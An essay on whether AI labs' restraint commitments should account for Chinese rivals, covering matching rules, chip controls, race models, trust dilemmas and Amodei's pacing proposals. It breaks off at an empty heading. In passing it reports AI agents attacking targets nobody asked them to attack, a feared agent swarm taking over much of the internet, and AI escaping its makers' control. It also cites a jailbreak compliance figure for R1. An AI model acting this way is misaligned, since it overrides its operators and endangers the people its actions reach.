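Suppose all four steps hold. They still don't give a Western lab a right to match Chinese models. Let k be the capability of the best Chinese model, and M the lead that the democracies need. A lab that may only match Chinese labs can release a model x if:

s(x) ≤ k

The argument from national competition requires the best Western lab to release or at least possess a model with:

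s(x) ≥ k + M

With the Chinese lab at 85, permission to match it doesn't help a lab that already sells a model at 100. If the democracies need a lead of 15, their best lab has to be at 100 now, and at 110 once the Chinese lab reaches 95. This argument replaces the matching rule's maximum with a minimum that rises with every Chinese advance, and it sets no point at which a lab should stop. A company that had promised only to match its rivals could not keep that promise and also accept a duty to stay ahead of all of them.

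Something can survive of restraint, but it takes the form of time. As with Anthropic's commitment to delay while it leads, the leading country can spend on safety only the months by which its lead exceeds the minimum it needs. Amodei's example of a two-year lead, with six months for safety, implies that he would accept a lead of 18:

24 − 18 = 6

In May 2026 Anthropic put the American lead at "several months" or more. If the US needs a full year, a nine-month lead is three months too short.

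R1 barely moved the ceiling under the matching rule, because OpenAI was already selling o1, but it would have mattered more under a rule requiring a minimum American lead. Clark reported that, by Anthropic's assessment, R1 had temporarily cut that lead from 18 months to 6. If the minimum were 12 months, the US would have gone from six spare months to none. Amodei responded by asking for tighter chip controls, and did not suggest that R1 entitled Anthropic to release anything. Clark also wrote that the R1 models lacked capabilities that would create materially new national security risks, so Anthropic was worried about where DeepSeek might go next.

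#### Safeguards

National competition does not justify most safeguard matching, because a country doesn't become more powerful when its chatbots help people make nerve gas. Anthropic cites weak Chinese safeguards as a danger, and copying them would only add to it. CAISI found that an updated R1 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, while the American models it used for comparison complied with 8%.

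Testing before release is different because it takes time. If every month matters, a company has a reason to test less, and Anthropic warns that a close contest would put American and Chinese companies under this pressure. Anthropic sees that as a reason to build a larger lead, but a company behind schedule could as easily use it to justify skipping a test.

#### Open weights

Open-weight models are the one area where national competition might support matching and nothing more. In September 2026, Bessent told Congress that Chinese firms distil closed American models and that the US needs more open-source models of its own to push back (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). A good American open-weight model could win over businesses and foreign governments that now build on Qwen or Kimi.

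Anyone in China could also download an American open-weight model. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if a model is very powerful, he doesn't want China to get it through theft or release. An American open-weight model no stronger than the best Chinese one gives China little it doesn't already have, except for whatever the American model happens to do better. A much stronger one would give away the lead over China that the argument is meant to protect. The best Chinese model therefore sets a ceiling on how strong an American open-weight release should be, because the rival is Chinese. Someone worried only about American market share would have no reason to stay below that ceiling.

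### Whether a company may act on the argument

Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, used China as a reason against government action but left companies free to slow down. In Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he said "We cannot have a moratorium" because "we will lose our edge to China". He said of AI companies, "If they want to slow it down, they should".

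The two remarks are only partly consistent. A single company can slow down without the US losing its lead, and if a Chinese lab gets close, the company can reverse that decision more easily than lawmakers can repeal a law. But if every American lab took up Johnson's offer, that would affect the lead about as much as a moratorium would, though Johnson may have assumed they wouldn't.

Trump went further. Within days of Amodei's proposal that the industry slow down, he called the push a conspiracy that benefits China (Hsiao 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*). His objection applies to private restraint as well as public rules. Still, none of these officials asked a particular company to release a particular model, which would be a stronger demand than calling on the country to win.

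The difference matters because a company is badly placed to make the judgment itself. To know whether its restraint would weaken the country, it has to know what Chinese labs have built in private, how the Chinese army would use it, and what other American labs are about to do. Intelligence agencies know more about the first two, and the government can ask about the third. The company also earns money if it decides that the national interest requires a release. Anthropic's own case depends on elected governments deciding how the world uses AI. A company that broke a promise of restraint because of its own judgment about the balance of power would take that decision away from them.

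A government may fail to act, and a company that sees a Chinese lab about to overtake everyone can hardly wait for Congress. But the company could tell the government what it knows, offer officials restricted access to the model, and say publicly that it is considering a change. Those steps would address most of the danger to national power before any public release.

Governments also have tools that companies lack, including diplomacy. In November 2026 Bessent described a new dialogue with China about "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. He had earlier argued that China was willing to talk about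 AI only because the US was ahead. Anthropic likewise thinks safety talks go best when the US has a large lead.

A company that wanted to follow official US policy would have trouble identifying it. Before his September summit with Xi Jinping, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). In early November he was open to safeguards, according to the headline of Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026). Ten days later, Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he opposed global regulation. He consistently wanted the US to lead, but a lab can't infer from that how large the lead must be or whether it has to release its latest model.

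### Chip controls as a substitute for faster releases

Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can keep its lead either by speeding up or by slowing its rival down. He expected the US to need some acceleration, but the more it accelerates, the less time it has for care. Export controls on chips widen the lead without reducing that time.

A simple model shows how far they could go. Suppose American labs gain v points of capability a year. The Chinese labs gain u points through their own work, and by copying they close a fraction f of whatever gap exists. Each year the gap grows by v − u and shrinks by f times its size, so it settles where the two are equal:

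gap = (v − u) / f

The figures in the table are invented. Chip controls mainly reduce u, because a lab with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and smaller training runs. Measures against distillation reduce f.

| Policy | US progress per year (v) | Chinese labs' own progress (u) | Share of gap closed by copying (f) | Gap settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US labs go fast, no new controls | 20 | 8 | 0.8 | 15 |
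| US labs slow down, no new controls | 12 | 8 | 0.8 | 5 |
| US labs slow down, tighter chip controls | 12 | 4 | 0.8 | 10 |
| US labs slow down, tighter chip controls and less copying | 12 | 4 | 0.4 | 20 |

In the last row, American labs progress at little more than half their former speed and end up with a larger lead. This result depends on halving both u and f, and it's possible that no government could do that. If f can't be reduced, chip controls alone restore only part of the lead lost by slowing down. But the US stays ahead even in the second row. In this model, Chinese labs catch up completely only if American labs slow to the speed that Chinese labs can reach on their own.

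There is fair evidence that a shortage of chips limits Chinese labs. An analysis cited by Anthropic projects that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Executives at leading Chinese labs have called the shortage a main constraint, and an executive at a large Chinese cloud company described the effect of supplying export-controlled American chips as "huge, really huge". Another study cited by Anthropic estimates that with stricter controls the US would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector.

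The controls have gaps, however. Federal prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server company Supermicro, with diverting $2.5 billion in servers to China. Amodei had argued in 2025 that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and the alleged amount falls between the two. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models in Southeast Asian data centres full of American chips, which was possible because US law covered chip sales but not remote access. In November 2026 the US moved to limit several countries' ability to provide that access, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

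The US has also loosened its own controls on chip exports. Clark objected in 2025 when the government decided to license exports of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and that December Chhabra urged it not to allow exports of the stronger H200. 观察者网's *美财长大放厥词* (2026), a Chinese news article about a speech by Bessent, notes that the Trump administration had made an exception for the H200 by June 2026. Bessent said in the speech that the biggest risk in AI is China getting ahead. A government that believes this has less reason to sell China the chips than to ask its own companies to skip safety work.

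Nvidia usually objects that export controls create customers for Huawei and so speed up China's own chip industry. Anthropic replies that China began its big state chip programmes years before the controls, and that they have produced little that can compete. No one knows whether this will still be true in ten years, but that matters less if, as Amodei thinks, the contest depends on the next few.

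Chip controls can't do everything that a faster release might. They don't affect models that Chinese labs have already published. They also take time to work, because labs keep the chips they have, so new rules would come too late if a Chinese lab were weeks from a decisive capability. And they fail when progress is cheap, as when DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 for about $300,000 of computing.

Only governments can impose export controls, but a lab can take smaller measures of its own. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China and other restricted regions. A lab can also watch for distillation, guard its weights, and withhold its strongest model from the public while defenders use it. Withholding the model is itself a form of restraint, and it leaves Chinese labs with less to copy.

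## The view that counting Chinese labs turns restraint into a race

If national competition obliges the best American lab to stay ahead of every Chinese one, that lab is never permitted to stop. Some critics think the problem arises earlier, as soon as a restraint rule takes Chinese labs into account. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes the reasoning they fear, which Thompson often hears in conversations about AI safety. The argument is that America must slow down before it builds an AI that escapes human control, but it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Many people who defended American strategy to him this way first admitted that they were not experts on China.

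The critics make four arguments: there will always be a rival if the rule counts every lab, Chinese labs can use the same rule, talk of a race helps to start one, and winning may not make anyone safe.

### Finding someone to point to

The more developers a rule counts as rivals, the more likely it is that one of them is doing whatever releases the others from the rule. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

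A strict matching rule withstands this objection, because a rival raises the ceiling only by releasing a better model than anyone else's. Most of those 72 programmes will never release one, and even R1 was hardly such a model.

Rules that depend on what a lab can prove about its rivals are much more exposed. Anthropic's commitment to delay while it leads applies only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model. Suppose it can be 95% sure of this for each of three American rivals, and 80% sure for each of five Chinese labs, which are harder for it to see into. If these judgments are independent, its confidence that nobody is close is:

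American rivals only: 0.95^3 ≈ 0.86

With the Chinese labs: 0.95^3 × 0.80^5 ≈ 0.28

Nobody would call 28% clear evidence, even though no single lab looks likely to be close. The figures are invented, and real judgments about the labs aren't independent, because a chip shortage holds back all five Chinese labs at once. Anthropic could therefore be more confident about the group than the sum suggests, but each extra lab still makes the commitment easier to escape.

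The same would happen if the five labs were French. A lab that wanted its rule to keep working could leave out every developer more than a stated distance behind, whatever its country. That would address the problem better than leaving out Chinese labs.

### More racers, and what they know about each other

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n teams has a random ability c between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so a team can improve its chances by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

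A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, the team considers another team's success as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others are doing.

The table shows the chance of disaster that their formulas give when μ is 2 and e is 1.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
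|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, including its own | 0% | 60.0% |
| Only its own ability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Everyone's ability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Here, more teams and more knowledge both increase the danger. Adding teams can reduce the risk in one case, when teams know only their own ability and ability matters much more than cutting corners. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

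Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, uses this exception against Anthropic's *2028* paper. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he doubts that a large American lead would necessarily be safer. But the passage he quotes is about the number of teams. On the size of the lead, the model supports Anthropic, at least when everyone knows everyone's ability. The leading team's safety is then:

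s = Δ / e

Here Δ is the leader's advantage over the second team, and s can't exceed 1. A bigger lead means more safety.

The model is a poor guide to whom a restraint rule should count, because adding a team to the model adds a real competitor, while DeepSeek exists whether or not a rule counts it. An American lab that ignores Chinese releases may behave as though it had fewer rivals, but a Chinese lab may still finish first. The model also gives the whole prize to whoever finishes first. An article in Lawfare objects that competition in AI has no finish line, and that people quickly copy and distil what others have learned. If that's right, a team that comes second loses less than it would in the model, and teams have less reason to gamble.

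### When both sides use the rule

A lab in Hangzhou can make the same promise of restraint as a lab in San Francisco. Critics fear that each will then cite the other's releases forever to justify its own. Strict matching doesn't lead to this, since a lab that only matches never raises the limit. The lab that is behind may catch up, and then both wait.

The two sides do race if one of them matches and the other insists on a lead. Suppose Chinese labs match the best American model, and America wants to be 15 points ahead:

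| Round | Best US model | Best Chinese model after matching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 115 | 115 |
| 3 | 130 | 130 |

Each side can truthfully say that it is only responding to the other, and neither policy requires anyone to stop. The critics' fear is therefore justified for the argument from national competition and for rules that let each lab go slightly beyond its rivals, but not for the promise only to match them.

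Defenders also reply that matching a lab that trails can't speed up the leader. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives this some support. In its model of two competing firms, the risk of disaster depends only on the more advanced firm's technology. If the leading lab's capability is at 100, an American lab that releases a model as good as a Chinese one at 85 adds nothing to that risk.

But a leader may cut safety when a rival gets closer. With e at 1, the formula from Armstrong and colleagues gives a leader with an advantage of 0.6 a safety level of 60%. If a Chinese lab in second place halves the gap, the leader cuts its safety to 30%, even though nobody has overtaken it. An American lab that then draws level with the Chinese one makes no further difference, because only the nearest rival counts. So the reply works for a lab that matches from behind, but it doesn't cover a leader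 that treats an approaching Chinese lab as a reason to hurry.

Falling behind may also make a lab less careful about safety. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports this with an experiment on human participants, though a simplified game is weak evidence about what DeepSeek would do.

#### Reasons to stop

Both sides also have some reason to stop, since a disaster would hurt them both. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when this is enough to restrain two firms that care only about profit. Each firm chooses how fast to develop, up to a maximum speed, while safety research advances at a fixed speed below that maximum. Whenever the leading firm's technology is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

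If the firms start level with each other and with safety, both do at least as well by keeping pace with safety as by racing forever when:

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

λ is the yearly risk of disaster that racing brings, expressed as a constant rate. α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If both firms' profits would grow by 20% a year in a race, and safety research moves at half the maximum speed, the threshold is:

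(1 − 0.5) × 0.20 = 0.10

Mutual pacing would be better for the firms than mutual racing only if they faced a risk of at least 10% a year, and even then each firm might not keep to it. In the model, both firms race when risk is low. At intermediate risk, either racing or pacing can be stable, and at high risk only pacing can. The pacing strategy looks much like a matching rule, in which the leader pauses at a chosen distance ahead of safety until either safety or its rival catches up.

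Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies but think their results might also apply to the US and China. If so, the outcome depends heavily on whether the two sides agree about the danger. A Chinese lab that puts the yearly risk at 1% would race past an American lab that puts it at 15%.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. A firm that can hide its internal models for a while can build a lead before its rival responds, so it has more to gain from cheating. Distrust can do even more harm than secrecy. *Racing to Ruin* assumes that a firm that stops can't start again, and that each firm may suspect the other will never stop. If trust is low enough, both continue until disaster strikes.

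Western labs already talk this way about each other. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Counting Chinese labs as competitors adds several developers that Western labs have even less reason to trust.

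### Talk of a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, calls the race with China "the most dangerous fiction". Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of China racing the US to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He thinks the story is dangerous partly because it could come true. American companies tell Washington that China is racing, Washington removes safety rules so the companies can go faster, and Beijing decides it has to race too.

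Good evidence supports the American half of this view. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research with Ó hÉigeartaigh, repeats a report that Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project". One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2024, opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models warned that it would let China take the lead. After R1's release, David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, said it showed that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order on AI. OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

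The evidence for the Chinese half is much thinner. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology, was in Shanghai when the administration published that plan, which opens with the claim that the US is in a race. A Chinese participant at one meeting said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safeguards. That is how the prophecy would start to fulfil itself, but it is one person's remark. Rendall and colleagues say only that China may feel compelled to race.

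Beijing probably cares more about what Washington does than what American companies say. Rhodium Group describes a snowball effect in which the US tightens technology controls and a cornered China looks for leverage, possibly over Taiwan. That risk complicates the case for chip controls as the careful alternative to faster releases. Ding also thinks tighter controls will undermine cooperation on safety, though he allows that they might be worth it. Rendall and colleagues, however, take the exception for Nvidia's H200 chips as a sign that Washington isn't consistently racing either.

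A restraint rule need not add to any of this, because a clause that treats DeepSeek like any other developer with a strong model isn't talk of a race. A lab could explain releasing a model by saying that an equally capable one is already available or that China is about to win. Only the second explanation signals to Chinese officials that they are in a contest for supremacy.

The usual reply is that the rivalry exists whatever people call it, and the critics mostly agree. *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 essay by Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke in The Wire China, accepts that competition between the two countries is inevitable for now. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* also calls the competition real and the risks genuine. But two countries can compete for customers and military advantage without both trying to reach superintelligence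 first. Whether the two are in that race depends on what China wants.

### What China's government and labs are trying to build

Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that its top leaders had not made AGI a national target. The government mainly wanted businesses to use AI, so that the economy would depend less on cheap exports.

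The government's official plans fit this description. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that the country will "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The government also hasn't moved to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state project would require. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) described officials in September as focused on widespread domestic use of AI that they can monitor and steer.

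A secret programme wouldn't appear in a published plan. But it would need enormous amounts of energy and many chips, and Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that any country could hide a project of that size from a rival. (They were writing about an American project, but the same reasoning applies to a Chinese one.)

The labs are more ambitious than the state. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu (or Z.ai) and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Transformer points out that they invest a fraction of what Western labs do, and that Zhipu has raised about $2 billion, whereas Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. This comparison makes the argument look stronger than it is, because Zhipu is a start-up and a company like Alibaba can pay for AI out of its other businesses.

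Low spending may also reflect a lack of chips more than a lack of interest. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes Chinese developers' focus on other kinds of progress to both industry constraints and government policy. China might stay out of a race even with plenty of chips if policy explains that focus, but if the chip shortage explains it, selling China more chips could lead it to join the race that Ó hÉigeartaigh says it isn't in.

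Chinese scientists disagree about how to reach AGI. Zhu Songchun, who leads a Beijing institute for general AI, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, think true AGI needs a body and must interact with the physical world. They are less likely to rely entirely on bigger language models, but their views are weak evidence about DeepSeek, which builds them.

Evidence from 2026 makes the labs look more like racers. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in AI that improves itself. In November, jacquesthibs (2026) noted in *Trump on superintelligence* that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist had called self-improvement "a very plain idea". The writer had the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

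Officials are at least discussing the subject. That same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI whose goals threaten human survival. The article didn't call for a slowdown, and some readers took it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's 2025 account still describes the Chinese state fairly well but is becoming outdated for the labs.

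Capability matching depends on what a lab has released, so the lab's aims are irrelevant to it. Aims do matter when a rule depends on what a competitor will build soon, but even a lab that doesn't plan to reach a capability first may reach it shortly after the leader by following the leader's work.

### The value of winning

Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, argues in *The Race to What?* (2026) that Amodei's 2026 essay on pacing contradicts itself. He objects that Amodei fears AI will escape human control, yet assumes it will obey governments when he turns to China. This isn't quite fair, because in the passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei warns that Chinese projects will risk losing control of AI, and adds that they could dominate the democracies militarily even if they keep it. Amodei is less even-handed about US companies, which he describes as "carefully preventing" the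 same risk, though an American victory would protect nobody if they failed.

Katzke and Futerman make the most careful version of this argument. They assume that people who want to race are right that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. They then argue that if these assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous.

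China would see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack before the US could finish. America could avoid an attack if China didn't grasp the stakes, but then there would be no Chinese rival to race. America could also try to hide the project, but that probably wouldn't work. Or China might hold off because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that America had no time to spare for safety.

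Losing control of AI also becomes worse and more likely. An AI that could defeat any army would be a catastrophe if it stopped obeying its makers. A country could gain that military advantage only if its AI improved extremely fast, which would leave very little time to develop ways of controlling it. Finally, even an obedient superintelligence would give whoever ran it overwhelming power at home, perhaps enough for a coup that ended American democracy, which the race was meant to protect from China.

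A large lead is therefore less comforting than Amodei suggests. Bauschard thinks it could look to China like "a closing window". IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the size of the gap would threaten China, regardless of who reaches superintelligence first, and that China would probably keep its power if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's. If so, a large American lead would give China a reason to act.

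#### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back, provided that the other does too. They illustrate this with made-up payoffs:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10 each | US 0, China 2 |
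| US races | US 2, China 0 | 1 each |

Let q be the probability that China holds back. The US does better by holding back if:

10q > 2q + (1 − q)

That is true whenever q is more than 1/9, so even a small chance of Chinese restraint would be enough. But this threshold depends heavily on the low value given to racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the US would need q to be more than 1/2. If it were worth more than 10, the trust dilemma would become a prisoner's dilemma, and the US would race whatever it expected China to do. Amodei and his critics disagree largely about how much racing alone is worth.

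Katzke and Futerman also explain why a government might race despite the danger. Suppose the US is about to build superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if the US stops, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. A government that cares only about its own survival will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%.

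The evidence about Chinese aims matters to the decision because, if American officials thought the Chinese risk was 5%, the same reasoning would lead them to stop. The example also assumes that the Chinese danger disappears once America has gone first, and that hurrying doesn't raise the 10% risk. Both assumptions favour racing, and the second is hard to believe.

Ding rejects the premise of a decisive advantage, which Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument. He expects AI to spread through economies and armies over decades, as his research found with more than ten earlier technologies, including electricity, so no country would gain a decisive advantage from having the best model in a given year. He also doubts that China would adopt AI faster, because Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate. If he is right, there is much less reason to race, but Katzke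 and Futerman's warnings are also much weaker, since they depend on the same premise. A reader of his newsletter objected that Ding hardly considers the possibility that AI will speed up its own development. The objection is fair, given how much research AI already does at the leading labs.

These arguments concern a contest for superintelligence, which is very different from releasing a model as good as R1. Katzke and Futerman say explicitly that a country can pursue a general lead in technology without entering such a race. Bauschard agrees with Amodei that the US can't simply stop while China continues, and wants democracies to keep enough AI to defend themselves. He would judge any Chinese advance by what it lets one side do to the other, so a model that could break into American weapons systems unnoticed would be a reason to respond, but a higher place on a general leaderboard would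 not.

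## The view that restraint should depend on Chinese restraint

If the US and China would each hold back as long as the other did, either side can make a conditional offer. Dario Amodei made one on December 6, 2026. According to International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026), he wrote that neither Anthropic nor the American AI industry should pause alone, but "if there was a truly global, verifiable pause that included China, then yes". He rated the chances of such a pause "very low" but thought people should try anyway.

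People who take this view see Chinese labs as possible parties to an agreement as well as rivals. A lab's nationality matters in practice because it determines which governments would have to agree on the rules. If the French lab Mistral had made R1, France and the US could have put Mistral under the same rules as American labs. Putting DeepSeek, which did make R1, under those rules would take a deal with Beijing.

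### The three steps

In September, Amodei (2026) explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he had come to favour slowing down. AI had started to speed up the building of its own successors that summer, and in the Hugging Face incident a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. Under the slowdown he favoured, companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had.

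His first step is embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give a team from an outside organisation such as METR roughly the access an employee has. The team would check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Government supervisors sometimes work alongside bank staff in the same way. Anthropic committed to this step alone and asked governments to require it of other companies.

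The second step is coordination among democracies, whose frontier companies would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. The companies would also need to decide what to limit. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), a discussion for the Carnegie Endowment, lists as options capability thresholds, the use of computing power, and the split of resources between running current models and developing new ones. Leicht noted that the rest of the industry had hardly engaged with the details.

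Only in the third step would the US and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible". Amodei wrote that the steps need not come strictly in order, so the first two can go ahead without China. But he set a limit on them. As Bauschard summarises the passage, democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over Chinese projects. Let L be that lead in months, D the delay that pacing causes in the democracies, and C the delay in China over the same period. The democracies stay level or ahead if:

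D ≤ L + C

Amodei hoped to gain a year or two for safety work. If the democracies have a 9-month lead and want 18 months for that work, China's progress has to be delayed by the other 9.

The calculation is the same whether Chinese labs slow down because they agreed to or because they can't get chips. In his December post, Amodei expected most of the Chinese delay to come from export controls, measures against distillation and better security at American labs. He thought China might also slow itself a little, because the Communist Party would see AI as a political threat, as it once saw its technology companies. Negotiation would add some restraint, such as incident hotlines and a ban on the most horrific military uses. For anything short of a full pause, his plan depends on China being slow but doesn't require its agreement, though he would welcome it.

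### Speed limits

In his second essay, published on November 30, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

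Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* that it also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people from core research to safety, alignment and monitoring, according to 杨 (2026) in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*, an article on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

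In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated how much time these measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress. The estimates are medians from very wide ranges.

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
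| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The pretraining delay bought only two or three days in the same model, though Lifland thought that slightly too low.

The steps Anthropic takes without waiting for China therefore cause delays of weeks at most, while the rules Amodei wants Congress to pass could cause delays of months. If the American lead were six months and Chinese labs did not slow down, a 14-day wait across the industry would use up about one month of that lead, and the longer wait could use up five. Amodei's speed limit does not require China to sign an agreement, but the limit from his first essay still applies to it.

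### What Amodei makes conditional on China

In November Amodei called pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". Six days later he supported a global pause that included China. The statements are compatible if in November he meant only the pauses being proposed at the time. But his reasons in November included AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely, as well as the danger of authoritarian states building it first. Chinese participation removes only the last of these reasons, so he seems to have given up part of his earlier position.

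He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and he did not make this depend on Chinese restraint.

| Measure | Who acts | What it needs from China |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic, already under way | Nothing |
| 14-day wait and later pretraining | Anthropic, already under way | Nothing |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Frontier companies, if Congress requires it | No agreement, but the delay must fit within the lead |
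| Limits on pace among democracies | Companies and governments | The same |
| Stopping because safe AI looks impossible | Anthropic | Nothing stated |
| A full pause | Every country with frontier developers | Participation that others can verify |

The condition makes more sense for the American industry than for Anthropic. If every American lab paused, Chinese labs could catch up with all of them. If Anthropic alone paused, the US would keep most or all of its lead, and Anthropic would lose ground mainly to its American competitors. Competition with China is therefore not a very good reason for Anthropic to stay near the front, though Amodei may have good reasons, such as Anthropic's influence on how others behave.

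Other leaders have been less specific. At Davos, Demis Hassabis agreed that he would advocate a pause if every competitor joined. That condition is at least as demanding as Amodei's, because a single American or European lab could also keep it from being met. Hassabis also left open the familiar question of who counts as a competitor. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to the September essay. Their support for pacing doesn't show whether they would accept a pause, or what they would want from China first.

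Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduces a letter in which 1,224 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI. Such tools would make it practical to condition restraint on Chinese restraint. The employees wrote that every company and every country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask anyone to change pace yet. By mid-September, Leicht and Singer counted nearly 1,400 signatures.

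Karpf argues that AI companies should not police themselves. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A conditional promise makes this problem worse if Anthropic also decides whether China has met the condition, because Anthropic would then be judging whether it may continue work that it profits from.

### Foreign rivals in American law

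Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that Amodei answered the worry about China by arguing that the US has other ways to restrain it, and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Amodei backed three bills on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. AI Overwatch would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to China, and Chip Security would require exporters to be able to check where their chips end up. These bills would slow China, but they would not loosen the rules for American labs when China catches up.

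A pacing law could also do that if Congress included an exception, but an automatic exception would have all the problems of a matching rule. Suppose Congress had limited American labs in 2024, with the limit to lapse once a Chinese lab released a model as good as the best American one on a stated test. If the test had been the AIME, R1 would have ended the limit in January 2025 by beating the best released American model by less than a fifth of a problem, even though it trailed OpenAI's unreleased o3 by 17 percentage points.

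Letting an agency decide when to grant an exception would avoid this, because officials could look at several tests and at internal models. But companies would then lobby the agency every time a Chinese lab published something. Amodei's own proposal, as worded, gives the agency discretion to lengthen the wait. He also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. If Congress agreed, a federal exception for foreign rivals would not free a company from a stricter limit in California.

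### How China responded

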